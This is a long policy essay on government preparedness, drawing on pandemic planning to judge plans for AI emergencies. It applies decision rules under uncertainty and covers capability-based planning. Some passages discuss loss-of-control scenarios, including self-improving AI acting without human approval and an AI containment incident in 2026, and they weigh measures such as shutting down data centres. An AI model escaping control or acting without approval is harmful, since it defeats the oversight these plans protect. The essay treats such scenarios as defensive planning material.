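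One part of the follow-up did help, the Pandemic Influenza Bill that officials had drafted. It became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act and helped Parliament pass the Act so quickly. The draft lacked some of the powers the government turned out to need, but ministers could amend it, while other parts of the response had to start from nothing.

Buying protective equipment was one of those parts. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Inquiry later criticised the waste of billions of pounds on equipment and a special lane for favoured suppliers. The Inquiry called for a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement. A stockpile target would not have solved that problem, because officials would still have needed to know how to buy from unfamiliar suppliers while every other government was buying too.

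### Pegasus and the new strategy

Britain held a far larger rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. About 6,000 professionals took part in each of its three phases, a minister told the House of Lords (2026) in January. The exercise involved every government department and simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). An enterovirus was a sensible choice because it made participants deal with something other than influenza or COVID-19.

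The main days of the Pegasus exercise were three weeks apart. Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, objected in the same debate that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, while participants in Pegasus could rest and regroup between sessions. The minister replied that much of the value lay in making sure people knew each other and the right processes existed. Both points seem right, but the minister's describes a more modest test than the size of the exercise suggests.

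Even so, Pegasus found that the government needed to make clearer who decides what, particularly for local responders. The Inquiry and the government disagree about how to organise the response. Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each danger, and to put the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in charge of preparing for the largest emergencies. The UK government (2025) kept the system, arguing that departments have the expertise and know their own sectors, but made the Cabinet Office a co-leader. It promised to publish a guide to each department's responsibilities by the end of 2025, but the guide was still listed as work to be done in March 2026.

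The list is in the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaces the strategy of 2011. The new strategy covers five routes of transmission, including touch and insects, instead of one disease. The section on England, by the UK government (2026), promises to:

- estimate the cost of departments' response plans in advance;
- finish a draft law by March 2027 with separate parts that Parliament could choose from to suit the disease;
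- replenish stocks of protective equipment and test plans to distribute it at least once a year;
- prepare options for slowing an outbreak, with estimates of their costs and benefits.

About £1 billion of health protection funding supports the UK's new pandemic strategy in the current spending period. The UK Health Security Agency is also to build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. The lack of these services was among the worst gaps in 2020, and six years later the government was still only promising to build them.

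The strategy answers many of Hallett's criticisms, but it says that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and that it leaves out operational roles, which are set out in internal documents that outsiders can't check. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called Britain underprepared and its resilience plans "largely out of date", because they deal with single emergencies rather than several that happen together or trigger each other.

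The full report on Pegasus had not appeared by early December 2026, 13 months after the live exercise ended. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The government said it might need up to 12 months, then decided to wait for a fourth phase on recovery. It now promises the report for winter 2026, a deadline it has not yet missed. In an intelligence explosion, a report this late could be useless because the systems in the scenario might be obsolete by the time anyone read it.

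### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Britain's failure might not be typical, but the Global Health Security Index allows a comparison of 195 countries. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit gave each country a score out of 100, based on 140 questions about topics such as laboratories, laws and emergency plans. The average was 40.2. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Britain also ranked first for rapid response. South Korea ranked ninth, and New Zealand, which recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, ranked 35th.

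Early studies found that the scores had little predictive value. Haider and colleagues (*Epidemiology & Infection*, 2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected COVID-19, or between the scores and death rates. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the rankings of rich OECD countries poorly matched their performance early in the pandemic. But these studies used reported figures, which can make a well-prepared country look bad because good laboratories identify more of its COVID-19 deaths. An older population can also make it look bad because older people are more likely to die of the disease.

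The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tried to correct for this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) by estimating true infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusting for factors such as age. The index still had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died.

Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted each other, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40.3%. Causation is a large assumption, because trust may partly reflect other things that also help in a pandemic, such as honest institutions or good past performance.

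Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*, finding that higher scores on the index were associated with lower mortality. They measured excess deaths, the number above normal, which includes deaths that countries failed to report as COVID-19. After comparing each country's figure with what its age structure would predict and adjusting for income, they estimated a coefficient of −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

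This corrects the most obvious flaws in the early work, but the result did not hold with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Some members of the team had also worked on the index. General preparedness probably helped somewhat, on average, though the evidence isn't strong. Even if the association is real, the two highest scorers did badly, and an index that counts laboratories and laws doesn't measure whether leaders will use them in time.

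### What South Korea and Taiwan changed

MERS reached South Korea in 2015, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government withheld the names of affected hospitals and struggled to trace contacts. Afterwards it changed the law to let investigators obtain phone location and card payment records during an outbreak, and to let regulators authorise test kits quickly in an emergency. It also hired more investigators and gave the head of the disease control agency a higher rank.

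The agency also kept practising. On December 17, 2019, about two dozen specialists rehearsed their response to a mysterious pneumonia in a family returning from China, as Reuters reported the following March. They used the exercise to work out how to test for an unknown coronavirus. On January 27, with four confirmed cases in the country, officials met test manufacturers and asked them to start work on test kits. The officials approved the first kit a week later.

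Taiwan made similar changes after SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003, setting up a command centre for health emergencies the next year. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists at least 124 measures that the authorities took in the five weeks from January 20, 2020. Officials had begun checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, well before the World Health Organization declared an emergency. In late January they combined health insurance and immigration records within a day, so that doctors could see where their patients had travelled.

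By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 Covid deaths among 52 million people, Taiwan seven among almost 24 million, and Britain more than 70,000. Preparation can't explain the whole gap, because Taiwan is an island, South Korea has no open land border, and people in both places remembered a recent epidemic and readily wore masks. Both had thousands of deaths when the Omicron variant spread in 2022, although most people had been vaccinated by then.

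SARS also struck Canada, where it killed 44 people. The country held inquiries and created a national public health agency, yet it recorded more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, so going through one disaster doesn't guarantee a good response to the next. South Korea and Taiwan stand out because they turned what they had learned into legal powers, staff and databases that officials could use on the first day.

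### Vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

The most successful part of the American response followed no existing plan. President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, four months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The health and defence departments ran the programme jointly and backed several vaccines based on different technologies, so that one failure would not end the effort. The programme also paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Companies would normally wait, because they lose most of that money if a vaccine fails. For the government, the possible waste was small compared with the harm from a longer pandemic.

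Regulators authorised the first vaccine in the United States on December 11, less than a year after the virus's genome was published. It came from Pfizer and BioNTech, which had declined development money from Warp Speed but accepted a $1.95 billion advance order for 100 million doses. Moderna's vaccine, which the government had supported throughout, followed a week later.

The improvised response relied on existing research and institutions. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, the technology in both vaccines, which lets developers design a new vaccine from a genetic sequence. Work on MERS had shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. Moderna and government scientists therefore settled on a design within days of seeing the genome, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16, two months before Warp Speed existed. The programme also drew on existing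 contracting powers, hospital networks that could run trials, and the army's logistics staff.

Distribution was the weakest part of the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, and the part with the least earlier work to build on. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. Overstretched state and local health departments had to organise most of the injections, and they had received little money to prepare.

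Britain had a similar success with drugs. The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the protocol, and by June 2020 it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial was new, but it relied on the existing national health service and its research network.

### Plans, capabilities or improvisation

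These cases most strongly support standing response capabilities, meaning things a government can already do when a crisis begins. Several of the British officials responsible for the old approach now agree. Sir Christopher Wormald, then the top civil servant in the health department, told the Inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, said it was impossible to prepare a specific response for every eventuality, but that some capabilities are useful in many of them.

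Plans still mattered because they helped determine which capabilities existed. Britain lacked large-scale contact tracing partly because its strategy assumed that containment would fail. South Korea's test approvals and Britain's draft bill also came from planning. Both worked because planning had left South Korea with a legal procedure and Britain with a text that people could use.

Improvised responses worked best when they could combine existing resources in a new way. That gives some hope for AI, since nobody is likely to foresee the exact course of an intelligence explosion. But Warp Speed took seven months from its announcement to the first authorised vaccine. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, those seven months would contain almost six years of progress at today's rate. The faster events move, the more of these resources a government needs to have beforehand, such as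 staff who can investigate an AI model or an agreed way to stop a computing job in a data centre.

### Tests for an AI plan

The pandemic record suggests six things to look for in any plan for an AI emergency:

- A named owner. The plan should identify one office that decides and a deputy who can take over. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants formal cover even for the prime minister, after Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020. For AI, the owner also needs to stay the same if an apparent cyberattack turns out to be a loss of control.
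- Legal power. Somebody should be able to point to the law that permits each step, or to a finished draft. The Inquiry adds a safeguard: emergency regulations that bypass normal scrutiny should typically expire within two months. Without limits of this kind, a plan to control AI could itself become a means of seizing power.
- Money. The plan should include a cost estimate and a source of funds that officials can use at once. An unfunded promise to secure backup systems is the equivalent of Alaska's missing barge.
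- Staff. There should be a list of people who have the skills, security clearance and time to do the work. After Pegasus, local responders reportedly lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.
- Rehearsal. The people who would carry out the plan should practise it, under sustained pressure and without knowing the scenario beforehand.
- Recorded corrections. Each weakness needs an owner, a deadline and a public record of whether anyone fixed it. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) provides a dashboard that tracks the Inquiry's recommendations, which is more than Britain had after Cygnus.

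These tests show whether people could use a plan, but not whether it deals with the right emergency. Britain's influenza strategy had a responsible department and a serious rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, but the exercise was still based on the assumptions that the pandemic would be influenza and that it would spread. An AI exercise could have the same flaw if the agency that wrote the plan also wrote the scenario. Outsiders should therefore design some of the exercises to challenge the plan's main assumptions, for example by having the developer refuse to cooperate or a much more capable model come out halfway through.

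## Why does preparedness decay between crises?

Even a good plan may not be needed for decades, and it tends to lose money, staff and attention in the meantime. Elections explain much of this, because politicians have to fund preparation now, while the benefits may come under a successor or not at all.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they compared votes for the president's party in 3,141 American counties with federal spending on natural disasters there over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They followed the same counties over time and adjusted for national swings to estimate whether the party did better where it had spent more.

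Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Only direct payments won votes, and relief that went to public purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that began and ended within a single term.

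Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimate total savings of about $15 per dollar after allowing for later savings, interest and wear. The $7.37 figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

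Later work suggests that voters are not always short-sighted. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage, but responded far more to what officials did about it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which the public cared as much about preparedness as about relief. Information about past losses increased support. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a study in *Political Behavior* that also attributes opposition to missing or mistaken information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties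 back it and officials explain what it is for.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can tell a pollster they favour preparation without basing their vote on it. The federal programmes also cost less than a dollar per American per year, so many voters probably never noticed them. Politicians who want credit for preparing have to make sure voters know about it.

### The politician's arithmetic

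Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $30 billion of harm in a crisis. If the crisis has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes within a four-year term is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^4, or about 8%. Over 20 years the chance is 33%, and the programme would prevent $10 billion of harm on average, so the country should buy it. But the president who funds it will most likely have left office before it is needed.

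Whether the programme helps the president politically depends on what share of the prevented harm voters credit to the president. The table shows the share needed to offset the cost, first if the programme works immediately and then if it takes two years to build.

| | Hazard of 2% a year | Hazard of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crisis within the term | 8% | 76% |
| Expected harm prevented within the term | $2.3 billion | $22.8 billion |
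| Credit needed, if the programme works at once | 43% | 4% |
| Credit needed, if it takes two years | 88% | 13% |

Preparation is therefore much more attractive when a crisis is likely and near. An annual risk of 30% also favours quick measures, because there is a 51% chance that the crisis arrives before a two-year programme is ready. That 30% is cautious by the standards of the AI industry, where many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

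If voters give leaders no credit for preparing, as Healy and Malhotra's results suggest, a higher risk of a crisis doesn't increase the political reward for it. It does make a leader more likely to be in office when the crisis comes, and so to take the blame. But leaders act on the risk they believe in, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month.

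### Panic and neglect in public health

Public health officials call the usual pattern of preparedness a cycle of panic and neglect, and medical stockpiles have followed it. The US national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, largely failed to replace them, and had about 12 million usable ones when COVID-19 arrived. California bought mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million masks in 2006, when officials feared bird flu. Five years later, facing a budget deficit, the state stopped paying to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year.

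The White House has repeatedly opened and closed offices for pandemic preparedness. President Obama's staff set up a biosecurity team in the National Security Council after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The Trump administration dissolved it in 2018, although some officials argued that the work continued elsewhere, and President Biden restored it in 2021. In 2022, Congress created a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in response to failures during the COVID-19 pandemic. That office once had about 20 staff, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*.

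Think Global Health reported that both offices were empty by the summer of 2025, after the head of the National Security Council team resigned in July. The administration has since given the newer office one health official and a biosecurity specialist, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. In the meantime, the country had a record measles outbreak. Full staffing might not have prevented it, but nobody in the White House was responsible for planning for something worse.

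Funding has followed a similar course. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* reports that global investment in research on pandemic tests, treatments and vaccines was still falling in fiscal year 2024, with treatments hit hardest. Large cuts to health and research budgets followed in 2025. American Oversight, a watchdog group, lists staff cuts at US health agencies, cancelled research on new vaccines and delays to billions of dollars in grants. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel, concluded in May 2026 that the world was not safer from pandemics, according to WHO's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026).

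Preparedness hasn't declined everywhere. Britain has put new money into its pandemic strategy, and countries adopted a WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2025. But governments were still working to finalise it a year later, six years after the pandemic began.

### How offices let plans lapse

Plans also decay even when no politician has decided to cut them, because staff leave and take their knowledge with them. If a quarter of an office's staff leave each year, only about 42% of those who took part in an exercise will still be there three years later, and the staff who replaced the others may know the plan only from reading it.

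A new team has little reason to take responsibility for its predecessor's work. The Obama administration left a pandemic playbook and briefed its successors on it, but they set it aside and forgot it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Britain may also have had a SARS plan, but if it did, nobody seems to have taken charge of it.

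Agencies also prepare for the last crisis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American preparedness money went to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that other spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. An AI office set up after a cyberattack could similarly concentrate on cyberattacks and neglect other effects of rapid AI progress.

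### Do the proposed remedies work?

Money that a law reserves for one purpose is secure only until legislators change the law. The 2010 health care law promised $15 billion over ten years for a prevention and public health fund, but in 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion of it, mainly to pay doctors' Medicare fees. A 2018 law set aside a share of federal disaster spending for local protection projects. The Trump administration cancelled the main programme in April 2025, but states sued, and in December a judge ruled the cancellation unlawful. Reserving the money in law therefore made it harder to remove, though the projects were still delayed by months.

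A legal duty has limits too. Congress required the pandemic office to exist but didn't make the president staff it, and it was left empty. Compulsory exercises have a better record where skipping them is penalized. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plants have had to rehearse their emergency plans with state and local authorities every two years. If serious weaknesses in the plans go uncorrected for four months, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to shut the reactor down. The threat of a shutdown keeps the exercises going, although no American plant has since had an accident that would show how well the plans work.

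The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended holding a pandemic exercise at least every three years, using outside "red teams" to challenge officials' assumptions, and reporting to Parliament on preparedness every three years. Its deadlines for publishing findings let outsiders notice that the Exercise Pegasus report was late, though they did not prevent the delay.

The Inquiry's most ambitious proposal was an independent statutory body to assess preparedness across the country. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026) records a June 2026 debate in which a minister listed the government's reforms. He mentioned a Cabinet committee, red teams, expert reviews and an annual statement to Parliament, but no such body. Even when independent auditors give good warnings, governments can fail to act on them. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned in September 2019 that a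 fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and governments had done little in response when COVID-19 appeared a few months later.

Arrangements last longest when those who neglect them soon face consequences. For AI, this suggests making a developer's permission to release models depend on regular exercises, rather than asking a ministry to run such exercises.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 produced

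The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 quickly drew Congress's attention. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced models, to include rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On September 10, senators from both parties were thought to be days away from introducing a safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By September 29, the talks had stalled, and no committee action was possible before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other bills.

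Voluntary promises came faster. OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Four customers had already sued, alleging that the companies broke competition law by coordinating the slowdown, so even sincere promises may be hard to keep without legislation. According to Lau and colleagues, the month's binding measures came from the states. California passed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

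Attention to AI has outlasted the September talks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. A White House task force has given developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

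The incidents produced some lasting law in California, a federal accord without legal force, and much better drafts than existed in the summer. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Londono (2026) welcomes this constraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute. He thinks it will push Congress toward light rules that don't sacrifice innovation.

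### Passing laws in the window after a crisis

Some reformers think large changes can pass only during a crisis. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, the lawyer Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission to build agreement quickly, and cites the one that investigated the September 11 attacks as a precedent. But Congress created that commission 14 months after the attacks, and did not pass the main law based on its work until December 2004, 39 months after the attacks. At the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, those 39 months would contain six and a half years of AI progress.

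Laws can pass much faster, with mixed results. In 1937 a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been arguing over a drug safety bill since 1933, and it passed one within a year of the deaths. That law is still the basis of American drug regulation. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after September 11. The government later used one of the act's temporary powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Most of them learned of the programme only from a leak in 2013. Congress repeatedly renewed that power before letting it lapse in 2020.

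Officials had ideas ready for both laws, but the drug bill had also been through years of public argument, whereas Congress had little time to examine the Patriot Act. A ready draft is therefore not enough. Passing one during a crisis is dangerous unless opponents have already had a chance to find its flaws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through their own bill before the new Congress met. Hearings on all three current bills in early 2027 would reduce the danger of missed flaws, whichever party acts after the next incident.

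Waiting for a crisis is riskier with AI than with medicines, because the first disaster might be irreversible. Even a law passed promptly could take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. That is a month longer than Chan and colleagues' central estimate of the time from full automation to tenfold progress. Officials could shorten the wait by hiring evaluators and drafting standards before the bill passes.

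## Which preparations make sense when nobody knows how fast AI will advance?

Whether it is worth paying to hire evaluators before a law passes depends partly on how fast AI advances. Governments usually prepare for the future they think is most likely, which works if the forecast is good.

Forecasts of AI progress are a weak basis for choosing preparations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Forecasters with the same training and data also often disagree. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to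 treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. They can look for preparations that would work in many futures instead of betting on one. According to Girven, RAND has run 52 sessions of its AI war games, using nine different scenarios, for this kind of purpose.

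Some people would plan for the worst instead. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want American leaders to prepare for the most challenging futures, and Sarma and colleagues think that tools built for hard scenarios often work in easier ones. But planning for one very bad scenario is no substitute for planning for a varied set. Britain's influenza plan assumed more deaths than COVID-19 caused and still proved of little use.

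### Regret, and rules that disagree

A measure's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available measure would have done in that future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this definition to rank climate policies across 100 models. It concludes that guarding against model error leads to faster emissions cuts.

Several ideas for choosing among measures build on this:

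- Minimax regret selects the measure whose greatest regret, across all the futures, is the smallest.
- Maximin selects the measure with the best worst result.
- A robust measure does acceptably well across many futures, though it may be best in none.
- A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every future considered.

The table below shows invented figures for the net benefit of three measures, in billions of dollars, compared with doing nothing. The government can afford only one measure.

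| Measure | No acceleration | Slow acceleration | Fast acceleration | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting scheme | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 56 |
| Team of AI evaluators | −1 | 10 | 30 | −1 | 30 |
| System for shutting down data centres | −10 | 5 | 60 | −10 | 12 |

Officials who think slow acceleration is most likely, and plan only for that, choose the evaluators. Those who use maximin choose the reporting scheme, which always gains at least 2. Those who use minimax regret choose the shutdown system, because they would lose so much without it in the fast future. If officials will accept a loss of up to 2, but want a gain of at least 10 whenever AI accelerates, the evaluators are the only robust choice.

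The reporting scheme is the only no-regret measure in the table, yet it has the greatest regret. This is possible because no-regret measures are judged against doing nothing, while regret is measured against the best alternative. A government that adopts only no-regret measures can therefore do much worse than it would have with the best alternative.

None of the rules is neutral. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, calls maximin decisions often too conservative. Minimax regret depends heavily on the most extreme number in the table. If the shutdown system were worth 40 in the fast future instead of 60, the greatest regret from choosing the evaluators would fall to 10, and the rule would select them. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could also get it by adding a far-fetched future.

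Going back to probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If the other two futures are equally likely, the shutdown system has the highest average value once the chance of fast acceleration exceeds about 19%, and reasonable people disagree about whether it does. The calculation can still help two officials who disagree about the system find out whether they are arguing about the odds, the benefits or how large a loss they would tolerate.

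### Plans that change course

Real choices usually involve more than three measures and a single decision. Robust Decision Making, a method that RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, starts with a draft plan and calculates how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions that make the plan fail, then revise it and test it again. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes doing the same for AI. But the method needs a model to calculate how a plan would perform. Flood engineers have good models, but nobody has a comparable one of how a government's measures would fare during an intelligence explosion.

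A related method, adaptive pathways, relies less on calculation. Planners map out sequences of measures and choose signposts, which are observable signs that it is time to take the next step or switch to another sequence. The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London and the surrounding area from tidal floods.

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that opened in 1984, will eventually need an upgrade or a replacement. In planning for this, the Environment Agency used a central scenario in which extreme water levels rise 90 centimetres by 2100. Its worst plausible scenario was 2.7 metres, down from scientists' first guess of 4.2 metres. The work would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion, depending on the option. The agency risked leaving London to flood if it built only for the central scenario, but could waste a great deal of money by building for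 the worst.

The 2012 plan therefore committed the agency only to work that would be useful in any scenario, mainly maintaining and raising the existing walls. For each larger project, planners calculated the latest date for a decision by estimating when the water would reach the level that made the project necessary and subtracting the time needed to build it. The agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

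The signposts have already changed the plan. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes a 2021 review that found the sea was rising faster than before. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. It also allowed 10 to 15 years, instead of five, for planning the downstream upgrades.

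The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that deadlines may move if projections change, but the required wall heights will not. The agency needs rights to the land for all seven barrier options until it chooses one, because getting land in the estuary takes so long. The plan has shown that officials will move a deadline when the evidence changes. It hasn't yet shown that they will pay for a new barrier, or that others will do their part, which matters because the agency owns only 12% of the estuary's defences.

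Adaptive pathways work only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Planners get decades of warning about sea-level rise, but might get only months about AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it has automated more than half of AI research. A related measure, Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads, rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. At that speed, a review every five years would miss the whole event. Sarma and colleagues want far more frequent monitoring, but concede that many preparations would not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect.

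Suppose a fourth measure in the invented table has the government design and test the shutdown system now, and build the rest only when a signpost appears. If this yields −1, 6 and 50 in the three futures, its greatest regret is 10, lower than that of any other measure. But if the signpost appears too late for the government to finish the system, the result in the fast future might be −1 and the regret 61, the highest of any measure. Waiting makes sense only for the parts of a measure that a government can finish quickly. Slow parts, such as drafting the law, getting security clearances for staff and making arrangements with data centre owners, need to start early, as with the land beside the Thames.

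### Starting from what a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) adapts a method from American defence and homeland security planning. The researchers collect a wide range of AI crises and work out what capabilities a response to each would need, rather than asking which crisis is most likely.

They begin with four classes of threat and vary each along three yes-or-no questions, which they call binary axes:

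- For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself.
- For concentration of power, they are whether someone intends the outcome, whether that person or group has the authority to use the AI in this way, and whether the AI acts without human approval.
- For biological threats, they are intent, authority and concentration of access.
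- For cyber threats, they are intent, concentration of access and whether the AI acts without human approval.

Three axes give 2³ = 8 combinations per class, or 32 in total, though the paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. When several stories fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe. The axes let readers inspect the choice of scenarios. American homeland security planners once used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of response capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

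The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters judge every capability in every scenario on five criteria:

- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for it.
- Deployable (D): a competent government could use it in time without preparing specifically.
- Necessary (N): it has no realistic substitute, and the response fails without it.
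- Effectiveness (E), from 1 to 3: the lowest score means no noticeable difference, and the highest means that it changes the course of the crisis.
- Externalities (X), from 1 to 3: the lowest score means a cost in money and effort only, and the highest means severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk.

The first three are yes-or-no gates. Each scenario also has a severity, S, of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. A government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which the capability meets the rule's condition.

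| Rule | Condition | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | Helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N and E ≥ 2 | Helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N and E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | The same, in existential scenarios only |

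"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the earlier definition. A capability can rank first even if it is useless in some scenarios, and nobody checks whether its benefits exceed its cost.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they rated each of those at most twice. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. If this result holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it is willing to take. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships already exist with AI companies and foreign regulators.

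The results were different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions counted as decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself, while containment matters more in the smaller number of scenarios where it is useful.

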